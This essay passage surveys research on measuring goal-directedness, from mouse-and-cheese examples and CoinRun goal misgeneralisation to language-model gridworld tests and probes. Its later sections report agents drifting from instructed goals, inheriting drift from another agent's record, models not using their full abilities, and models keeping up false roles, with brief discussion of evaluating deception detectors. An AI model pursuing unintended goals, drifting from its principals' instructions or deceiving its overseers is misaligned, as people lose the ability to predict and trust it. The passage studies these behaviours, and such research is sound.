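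The answer also depends on what the observer puts on the lists. If we add the goal of being in the left-hand square, the answer for the mouse that always goes left rises from 1 per cent to 62 per cent, and the answer for the mouse that always finds the cheese falls to 62 per cent. The list of devices could instead contain only the rule "move towards the smell", with an unknown error rate. This rule and the goal of getting cheese give every sequence of moves the same probability, so the answer would be 50 per cent whatever the mouse did.

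### Balloons and walls

The comparison is more informative in larger worlds, where pursuing a goal and following a simple rule lead to different paths. In the gridworld of *Agents and Devices*, a triangle moves in four directions among walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is an agent, its goal is to reach one of the balloons, whereas if it is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and on what is directly in front of it. A device therefore has 24 possible situations and more than 10¹⁴ possible rules, before allowing for errors. The experimenters moved the triangle along various paths and calculated the probability that it was an agent.

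| Path | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 0.00 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 1.00 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 1.00 |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then turns back to the green one | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

These figures are rounded. For the triangle that goes straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favour an agent by a little over 900 to 1. The slow route to the blue balloon still counts as an agent's because the difficulty of reaching that balloon makes up for the wasted steps. The calculation now gives a sensible answer for random movement, which it did not in the mouse's tiny world.

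The result for the triangle that turns back depends on the extra assumption that an agent may switch goals along the way. The probability of a switch at step *t* is set to 1/(*t* + 1). Without goal switching, any single goal would fit the path much worse than a device does, and the triangle would count as a device.

The list of goals didn't include avoiding walls. Adding that goal might have changed the result for the triangle that turns at walls, as adding the left-hand square did for the mouse. An observer could try to avoid choosing lists by including every goal and rule that a computer can represent, with more weight on the shorter ones. But then one of the rules could contain a complete planning program with a goal written into it. The extra description needed to treat an agent as a device would never be longer than that program, which limits how strongly the evidence could favour an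 agent. *Agents and Devices* suggests also penalising programs that take a long time to run, since planning is slow.

### Reversing the ice

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as anything could. They also object that when very few behaviours are possible, as with the mouse, every policy already has such a short description that mentioning a goal can't shorten it.

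They propose instead that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock isn't an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The screw-on lid presumably isn't one either, since it wouldn't change its thread to fit another bottle.

Their own example is a mouse that can't see where the cheese is on a given trial but can learn where it usually is. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips to the other side. If it chooses to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent.

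In the causal graph for this world, one arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a variable for the rule that governs each of these three variables: the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice, and the usual location of the cheese. An experimenter changes one rule while holding the others fixed, gives the mouse time to learn, and checks whether its policy has changed. If it has, the experimenter draws an arrow from that rule to the policy.

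| Mouse goes the way it chose | Cheese is on the right | Best choice | Chance of cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the time | 90% of the time | Right | 70% |
| 75% | 10% | Left | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | Left | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | Right | 70% |

In the third row, the cheese hasn't moved, but the mouse has to choose left to end up on the right. A program that always chose right would be just as successful as a learning mouse in the first row, but in the third row it would get the cheese only 30 per cent of the time.

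Further experiments can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. The experimenter can give out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a way of getting cheese. The experimenter can also make the mouse's position independent of its choices, so that they have no effect. If the mouse still adapts to the location of the cheese, it wasn't adapting for the sake of the effects of its choices.

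Kenton and colleagues combine these experiments into an algorithm that identifies the decisions and goals in a system. They prove that it identifies them correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best policy and that the experimenter can change the rules in ways the agent can learn about. The second assumption matters because even a mouse that learns well will go the wrong way if the ice is reversed for a single trial.

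### What the ice test makes of a thermostat

Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat whose heater now cools the room, which is almost the same as the electrician's mistake with the air conditioner. The thermostat doesn't change how it switches, so it isn't an agent by their test. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have reversed the switch, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Similarly, a simulated mouse whose policy is fixed after training will fail the test, but the mouse and its training process together may pass. The homeostat seems to pass without its designer, since it changed its own settings when Ashby reversed a connection, although it did so by random search.

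Kenton and colleagues hold that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the processes that create them. This gives the designer's purpose a more definite role, since we can ask how the device would have differed if the designer had expected different conditions. But the finished thermostat may still have a goal. When someone opens a window, it still brings the room back to 20 degrees. It responds to changes in temperature but not to changes in what its switch does. Classic definitions of goal-directed behaviour require only the response to temperature, so the ice test seems to be a better test of agency than of having a goal.

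The test also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. Suppose we leave the cheese out of the model and record only the mouse's choice and position. When we reverse the ice, the mouse's policy changes, so the algorithm identifies position as the goal, and the mouse appears to want to be on the right. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer, with variables for its blueprint, the finished instrument and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. If we omit the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision. They regard each answer as reasonable in its context, since somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer. Abel and colleagues use this dependence on variables to argue that agency is relative to a frame.

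The algorithm can also fail when agents share a goal. In an example where a human and a robot want the same outcome, it attributes all the decisions to one agent. It would presumably do the same for two mice that both benefited whenever either found the cheese.

### Counting bits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection to the ice test. They point out that nothing determines which variables count as rules of the world and which are ordinary variables. For a mouse that can sense the cheese, we could classify the cheese's location either way. The causal relationships would be the same, but the algorithm would find an agent in only one version.

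They propose a measure that doesn't need this distinction and gives a score instead of a yes or no. It is based on Dennett's intentional stance. They call it *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, and for the mouse it works like this:

1. Choose a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each level of success that is possible, find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other way. For the mouse, this means going to the cheese with some probability *p*, whichever side it is on.
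3. Choose the level whose predictions best fit what the mouse actually does.
4. Work out how much better these predictions are than a uniform guess, which here is a coin toss.

The second step allows for agents that make mistakes, and the randomness ensures that we assume nothing about the mouse except how successful it is. In symbols, the score is

max over *m* of the average of [log₂ *m*(move | side of the cheese) − log₂(1/2)],

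where *m* ranges over the policies from the second step, and the average is over what the mouse actually does. If the mouse always finds the cheese, the best *m* predicts every move with certainty. The score is log₂ 1 − log₂(1/2), or 1 bit.

If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, whichever side it is on, the best *m* gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. When the mouse goes that way, this prediction scores higher than the coin by log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. When it goes the other way, the prediction scores about 1.32 bits lower. The average gain is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32, or about 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures for these two mice are 0.69 and 0.19.

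| How often the mouse finds the cheese | Score for "get cheese", in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.28 |
| 0% | 1 |

A mouse that tosses a coin now scores 0, which is a clear improvement on an 80 per cent probability of being an agent. In the bottom half of the table, a mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the maximum score for "get cheese". MacDermott and colleagues explain that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident, and a mouse is unlikely to avoid the cheese every time by accident. They suggest making the score negative for anything that does worse than chance.

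The sign distinguishes a working thermostat from the one that the electrician wired to an air conditioner. If we treat each switching decision separately, a working thermostat scores 1 bit for moving the room towards its setting. Without the sign, the miswired one also scores 1 bit, because it always does the opposite of what would help.

Scores from different worlds aren't directly comparable, because the maximum grows with the number of options and decisions. A mouse that can go in four directions could score up to 2 bits per move, or 20 bits over ten moves. The units of utility don't affect the score, so doubling the value assigned to the cheese doesn't make the mouse more goal-directed.

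### Cheese on both sides

Now suppose the experimenter puts a piece of cheese on each side. The mouse gets cheese whatever it does, so every policy has the same utility, and the most random one is a coin toss. The score for "get cheese" is therefore 0, though the mouse hasn't changed. If the experimenter takes one piece away, a perfect mouse's score goes back to 1 bit. If both sides have cheese in half of the trials, its average score is half a bit.

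MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score is always 0 for an outcome that the system can't affect. They describe the score as a measure of the *evidence* that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness. An observer who watches a mouse between two pieces of cheese gets no evidence either way, so the mouse may still have its goal when there is plenty of cheese.

An environment can also make a mouse look more goal-directed than it is. Suppose the cheese is always on the right and the mouse goes right every time without sensing anything. It scores 1 bit, the same as a mouse that looks for the cheese. If the cheese is then equally often on either side, the first mouse's score falls to 0, while the second still scores 1. Similarly, an observer could tell the two robots in the valley apart only by moving the gap in the wall. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score applies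 only to the circumstances in which it was measured. They suggest that measuring it again after interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from spurious ones.

They tested the measure in a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where an agent must get from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind blows it an extra square upwards 30 per cent of the time. As they made the agent's policy more random, its score for the task fell towards 0. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four, and scored the best policy for each size. These scores fell too, because more policies would have succeeded, so success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. Cheese on both sides of the mouse is the extreme case, since every policy succeeds.

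The same experiments also used an algorithm to search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behaviour. The resulting scores stayed high as the goal grew, because the agent headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares in particular.

The search for a utility function needs limits. If the function can reward the moves themselves, the mouse that always goes left gets the maximum score for going left, and any other mouse with a fixed response to each situation gets the maximum score for its own moves. MacDermott and colleagues therefore restrict which outcomes the function may depend on. If it can depend only on whether the mouse gets cheese, the mouse can only want cheese, want to avoid it or be indifferent. If it can also depend on where the mouse ends up, being on the left is again a possible goal.

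Even a high score may not show whether the mouse wants something as an end or as a means. Suppose the mouse's moves affect its hunger only by affecting whether it gets cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the mouse's score for getting cheese is then at least as high as its score for satisfying its hunger. An observer who found that both scores were 1 bit wouldn't know whether the mouse wanted cheese for its own sake. In principle, the ice test can do better, because the experimenter can break the link between cheese and hunger and see whether the mouse still adapts to where the cheese is.

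### The case against an objective measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) use the mouse to argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They first remove the cheese. No policy is then better than any other at finding it, and random wandering looks the same as searching. They say this makes the definition too permissive, because any agent would count as directed towards anything it cannot influence.

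The formula implies something slightly different, since every mouse scores 0 when there is no cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this in a footnote but add that 0 is also the highest score available, and that all behaviours are therefore equally goal-directed. That description seems misleading, because a score of 0 means that the goal doesn't help to predict anything. But they are right that a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse isn't looking for cheese. The torpedo in the empty sea raised the same problem.

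In the next example, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse's score then depends on how finely the observer describes the world. The mouse doesn't affect the outcome if "the mouse is in the black hole" is a single outcome, but it does if going in from the left and going in from the right are different outcomes. Similarly, when there is cheese on both sides, a mouse that always takes the left-hand piece scores 0 for "get cheese" and 1 bit for "get the left-hand piece".

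Rajcic and Søgaard think this difficulty is very general. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or just not to be hungry. It might or might not be satisfied with cream cheese, or with cheese that it could eat only tomorrow. Any goal can be made more specific by adding another condition, and they see no general way to determine which version a system is pursuing.

A second mouse also makes the calculation harder. If two mice choose at the same time and each one's best move depends on the other's, the causal graph contains a loop and the standard method no longer applies. Even if one mouse moves first, the other may have to work out whether the first is walking away from the cheese as a bluff or because it has a poor sense of smell. Game theory has methods for such cases, but they require assumptions about what the mice know and whether they are competing, and the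 computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

Looking inside the mouse may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard aim this part of their argument at Xu and Rivera (2024), *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. Xu and Rivera compare how likely a policy is to result from optimising for a randomly chosen goal with how likely it is to be chosen at random from all policies. In a version for the mouse, the four fixed policies are going to the cheese, avoiding it, always going left and always going right. A random choice of policy gives "go to the cheese" with probability 1/4. A random choice between wanting and avoiding cheese, followed by the best policy for that goal, gives it with probability 1/2. The ratio is therefore 2 for going to the cheese and 0 for always going left. In practice, Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate such ratios from features of a policy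 or, for language models, from internal activity.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that many different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour, so there may be no common internal sign for a classifier to find. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence for a general conclusion, because each task was only to separate two sets of artificial data points, which is not much like pursuing a goal, and other methods might have succeeded.

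They also argue that part of the goal may lie outside the mouse. A mouse that has learned to find cheese may represent only "something yellow". If it is still looking for cheese, that must be partly because the yellow things around it are cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard's main argument is about what the score is supposed to measure. MacDermott and colleagues follow Dennett and justify attributing goals to a system on the grounds that this helps predict its behaviour. But several goals may predict the same behaviour equally well, each in its own context. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows only the relation between a system and the framework an observer uses to model it. They add that if we probe for intentional behaviour, "we will of course find instances of it".

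### An exact answer to a stated question

This last remark goes too far, because these tests often find no goal. A mouse that decides by tossing a coin scores 0 for getting cheese, and under the gridworld calculation, a triangle that runs in circles is almost certainly a device. In both cases the result depends on what the mouse or triangle does, even though the observer chooses what to test for.

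A relation can also be objective. Sugar dissolves well in water and hardly at all in oil, so its solubility depends on the liquid and the temperature. Once a chemist has specified both, anyone can check the exact answer. Similarly, a mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores about 0.28 bits for getting cheese when the cheese is equally often on either side. Someone who asked about another goal or put cheese on both sides would get a different number, but the two results wouldn't contradict each other.

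This kind of objectivity also remains when there is a second mouse. If we fix the second mouse's policy, we can treat it as part of the environment and calculate the first mouse's score as before. If both mice are learning about each other, the calculation may be too long for any computer, but the score can still have a definite value.

This reply leaves open which goal to ask about. The best way to narrow it down is to change the environment so that the candidate goals sometimes require different actions. Suppose we want to know whether the mouse is seeking cheese or yellow things. In half of the trials, we put yellow cheese on one side and nothing on the other. In the rest, we put white cheese on one side and yellow wax on the other. A mouse that always goes to the yellow side gets cheese half the time, so it scores 1 bit for "get something yellow" and 0 for "get cheese". A mouse that always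 goes to the cheese has the opposite scores. In the original world, where all the cheese was yellow and there was no wax, both mice would have scored 1 bit for both goals.

How much such experiments can reveal about a goal depends on the system. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a 2016 result that behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions. The observer must be able to see everything relevant and design new environments, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and equally well in every new environment. According to the paper, these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models. A programmer can, however, ensure that they hold for a simulated mouse.

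Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. The remaining disagreement is about goals that no experiment could distinguish. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that wants cheese would be satisfied with the legal right to some. We can answer most of their other questions, such as whether the mouse would accept cream cheese, by running a trial. But if a mouse would behave the same way in every possible world whether or not it cared about legal rights, it is hard to see what an objective measure would miss by not distinguishing the two cases.

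## Trained agents tested outside their usual surroundings

A programmer can write a simulated mouse's policy directly, but researchers who train a neural network choose only its environment and rewards, and must find out afterwards what it has learned to pursue. A well-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained agents cope with new levels. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right. The level ends when the character hits an obstacle, collects the coin or runs out of time, and only the coin brings a reward.

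### A coin that moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps. The coin always lay at the right end, next to a wall, and the agents learned to get there reliably. The researchers then put the coin in a random place within reach. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

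Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its abilities in new surroundings but uses them to pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded. An agent that had lost its abilities would have died or got stuck. The calculation from *Agents and Devices* can distinguish these two failures. On a 20-by-20 grid, it gave a 99.99 per cent probability that paths that kept leading to the goal's old position were an agent's, compared with about 7 per cent for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route.

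An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, because the coin may be in its way. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels where the coin's position was random, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

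Varying the coin's position during training prevents much of the problem. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels and found a large improvement. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level. These agents could find it anywhere in the level.

### Goals that training can't separate

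While the coin was always at the end, the same run achieved both goals and earned the same reward, so training could not distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end, even with more levels of the same kind. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls cases like this "goal-environment ambiguity", where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere.

A third possibility was that the agent was heading for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made an end wall that the agent could pass through.

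| Possible goal | Coin at the end | Coin in the middle | End wall lets the agent through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Run to the end | Go to the coin | Go wherever the coin is |
| Reach the wall | Run to the end | Run past the coin | Stop at the wall |
| Move right | Run to the end | Run past the coin | Keep going |
| What the agent did | Ran to the end | Usually ran past the coin | Kept going, 114 times out of 114 |

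Moving the coin changed nothing inside the agent, so it seems better to say that the move revealed the agent's goal than that it gave the agent a new one. The agent also carried on through the wall, past the place where every coin had been. We wouldn't explain that by saying instead that the agent wanted the coin and falsely believed that coins are always at the end, in the way we could say that the miswired thermostat believes it controls a boiler.

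The agent's function may still be to get coins, because its training rewarded only that. If so, its goal differs from its function, as with Wright's plankton, but its function matches the designer's purpose.

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in other games. A mouse that had always found its cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, rewarded only for opening chests, learned to collect keys and open chests with them in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. It sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

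Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that a trained agent's choices are usually quite orderly even between things that training never set against each other. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in small mazes. They then tested the agents in 276 environments, one for every pair from a set of 24 objects, which included colours and shapes the agents had never seen.

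To check whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that an agent chooses A over B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the scores. If three objects score 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose the first over the second 73 per cent of the time and over the third 88 per cent of the time. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

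These preferences depended on the order of training. Agents that learned to seek one object and then another still tended to favour features of the first, even when the second stage gave them no reason to. If both objects shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and learned less about the second object's new features. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training sequence alone, using a model with a few variables. An agent's history matters here because it leaves traces in the network. This is a weaker claim than Wright's or Millikan's claims about functions.

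### A language model and a useless key

The CoinRun agent got its goal from rewards. A language model, a network trained on large amounts of text, can also get one from a *prompt*, the text it responds to. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI. They gave it a map made of text symbols, told it to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible, and asked for one move at a time.

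The maps had 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares a side and six densities of wall, from an open floor to a maze without loops. Arghal and colleagues made ten maps of each kind and ran the model ten times on each map. On average, 97 per cent of its moves were optimal on the smallest maps and 79 per cent on the largest. The share of optimal moves fell from 100 per cent on open floors to 67 per cent in the densest mazes.

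They then changed the maps without changing the difficulty, by reflecting them, rotating them by a quarter turn, swapping the start with the goal, or exchanging rows and columns. None of these changes made a significant difference. Swapping the start and goal had the largest effect on the accuracy of the moves, but a difference that large would occur by chance about 18 per cent of the time. An agent that had learned to move right would have failed on many of the reflected maps.

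The model was less robust when the map contained something that looked like a goal. When it had to fetch a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached G in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent. Only about 3 in 100 of its moves were non-optimal, and 75 per cent of those went towards the key. On another map, two routes to G were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up that key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

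Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training text that keys usually help in games, and that this expectation competed with the goal in the prompt. But the prompt may be partly responsible, because even when there was no door, it explained how keys work and stressed that the model had to pick one up before opening a door. Someone could separate the two explanations by rerunning the test with a prompt that says the key is useless.

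These results come from one small model at its "low" reasoning setting, on maps it could see in full. When the researchers hid parts of the map, the model retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same.

### Unable or unwilling

When GPT-OSS-20B made bad moves in dense mazes, it may have been unable to find the route, or it may not have made full use of its abilities. Success rates alone can't show which, and neither can maximum entropy goal-directedness. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal, and measure it as

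GD = (*actual* − *random*) / (*best possible with its abilities* − *random*).

Each term is an average result. Suppose a model has five blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Two blocks picked at random would make a tower of about 15 centimetres. If the model measures blocks well enough to reach 17 centimetres but builds a tower of only 16, it scores 0.5. If it measures so badly that it could reach only 16, the same tower scores 1.

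To find out what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. For the tower, they asked the model to estimate the height of one block from noisy measurements, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of this size and always chooses the two blocks that seem tallest. The full experiment had four tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
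| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible |
| Plan and execute | Also build these towers, although some actions go wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupt the work |
| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance |

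The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, all of which are now old. Most did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to the maximum.

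The scores differed from plain success. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but these two scored very highly on it because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers when that was its only task, but was no better than the others at the larger task, so it scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

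The test covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model with a low score may still be directed at a different goal. For example, Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring every block ten times. The method also assumes that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. If a model doesn't try hard in the small tests either, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and its score will be too high.

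### From old behaviour to new surroundings

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an observer can learn from an agent's past behaviour about what it will do in other environments. It makes three assumptions that favour the observer. The agent chooses whatever its model of the world predicts will turn out best, the observer knows what the agent counts as a good result, and the agent's model correctly predicts the effects of its choices in its training environment.

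Even so, the observer may be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new environment. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, to help as many patients as possible recover. In training, 40 per cent of patients recover with A and 60 per cent with B. Now suppose someone uses the system for patients who also take a drug that sets their blood pressure to a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the training data equally well but make different predictions about these patients:

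| | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the drug, on either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the drug, on the first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the drug, on the second model | 80% | 40% |

The system will choose B if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second. Its past behaviour doesn't show which.

The reason is that only 40 per cent of the patients in training had this blood pressure naturally. All of them recovered with B and half with A, which gives B a lead of 20 percentage points in the whole population. The other 60 per cent never had this blood pressure, so the system may believe anything about how the drug would affect them. They could raise or lower B's lead by up to 60 points, so the system may expect a lead anywhere from −40 to +80 points.

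The observer can rule out A only if B's known lead is greater than the proportion of patients for whom there is no evidence. If 90 per cent of the patients had this blood pressure naturally and gave B a 20-point lead across the whole population, the remaining 10 per cent could not reverse the result.

Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of possibilities. But if both the agent and the observer know only that some part of the world now works differently, not how, the observer can't rule out anything. On one definition, a decision is fair if the same person would have done equally well as a member of another group. Behaviour can't show whether an agent intends to be fair in this sense, because that depends on what the agent believes would have happened in situations that never occurred.

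These limits don't contradict the proof by Richens and colleagues, because in that proof the observer chose the agent's instructions to find out what it believed. Here the observer only watches the agent do its usual job.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points to the assumption that the observer knows the agent's goal. In CoinRun, an observer who assumed the agent was after the coin would have been wrong about nearly everything it did once the coin moved. Bellot and colleagues briefly consider a medical AI with its own idea of recovery. If the system counts at least 90 per cent of the patients who really recover as recovered, the worst case for B's lead falls from −40 to −64 points. If nobody knows how the two ideas of recovery are related, behaviour in training does not limit what the system might prefer elsewhere.

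### Looking inside

If several goals and beliefs fit everything an agent has done, examining its internal workings might show which are correct. This is easiest when people can read the policy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of simple tests that lead to a move. In its training grid, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree was good enough for that grid, but a reader could see that the agent had not learned the general task of finding the goal. This is close to what Filan wanted, a way to recognise what a program is aiming at without running it.

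The CoinRun agent's goal is harder to identify, and looking inside its network could mislead us. One part of the network, the *actor*, chooses the moves, and another, the *critic*, estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of a level. Its estimate was much higher near the end, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. This fit the agent's behaviour, which also suggested that the coin wasn't the goal. But in the test with the passable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and the actor went straight through. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have predicted that it would stop there.

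The same caution applies to *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), which examines the critic of an agent trained for 10 billion steps in the survival game Crafter. The researchers changed one feature of the agent's observations at a time and checked how the critic's estimate changed. They found, for instance, that the value of a visible diamond depended on whether the agent had the iron pickaxe needed to mine it, and that the value of water depended on how much the agent had already drunk. These results are good evidence of what the critic has learned about the game, but weaker evidence of what the agent will do, since the CoinRun agent's moves didn't follow its critic.

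For GPT-OSS-20B, Arghal and colleagues used *probes*, small networks trained to recover information from a larger network's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70 per cent of the map's squares correctly from the model's activity just before it began to reason about a move. It nearly always marked G's true square as G, but often marked neighbouring squares as G too. Even on the largest maps, its best estimates of G's position and the model's own were less than two squares out on average. It recovered much less about the walls.

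After the model had reasoned, the probes' accuracy on the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while their accuracy on the model's next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent. Longer plans were easier to predict from the model's activity before reasoning, which let a probe predict the next five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning may shift the model from a broad picture of its surroundings to the move it is about to make.

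They also used the recovered maps to test whether bad moves made sense given what the model seemed to believe. About 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real map would have been right on the recovered one. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is a sensible way to separate errors of belief from errors of aim, but the figure probably overstates the case. There are only four possible moves and more than one is often right, so some wrong moves would be right on an inaccurate map by chance. In the densest mazes the figure was only 37 per cent. Overall, the model's moves also fit the real map better than the recovered one.

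Finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it there. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activity at one layer with its activity on a map where G or the model's own position was different. In 456 attempts this never changed the model's move, though replacing the activity at every layer at once did. Xu and Rivera's classifier has a related weakness. It could distinguish language models that had received feedback on one word-sized piece of each text from those that had received it on every piece, but this difference is in how the models learned and may have little to do with what they pursue.

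So far, internal evidence has been most useful for explaining why an agent fails and for suggesting what to test next. The CoinRun agent's behavior at the passable wall, rather than its critic, showed where the agent was going.

### A goal in the prompt

GPT-OSS-20B headed for G because of an instruction in its prompt. If the artifact is only the trained network, the prompt is part of its environment, and a new prompt can change its goal without changing its abilities. If the artifact also includes the prompt, changing the prompt creates a different artifact. The same choice arose when somebody connected the thermostat's control unit to a water tank.

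A user can give a language model a goal through a prompt, but the model receives both its instructions and its information about the world as text, and later text can weaken the effect of earlier text. A thermostat's user also chooses the goal the device pursues, but the thermostat has a separate part for that setting, so a cold night can't change it.

*Technical Report* (2025) describes agents instructed to maximise profits. All of them drifted from this goal to some extent under pressure from other text to pursue a competing one. They drifted less when the instructions added that profit was their "one and only goal". *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that more recent models resist such pressure better. But when researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. Their instructions were the same as before, and only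 the record was new. So to predict what such an agent will pursue, we need to know what it has read besides its instructions.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt can also give a model a role to play or change what it believes, rather than set a goal. When they told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it kept saying so under ordinary questioning, as though it believed it. When they gave it characters from a set of invented scenarios, it almost always dropped them once the user said it could stop role-playing. Until it is told it can stop, an agent playing a profit-seeking trader might make exactly the same trades as one trying to make a profit.

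Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation to tell such cases apart. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, we could tell the trading agent that the game is over, or offer it a profitable trade that its character would refuse.

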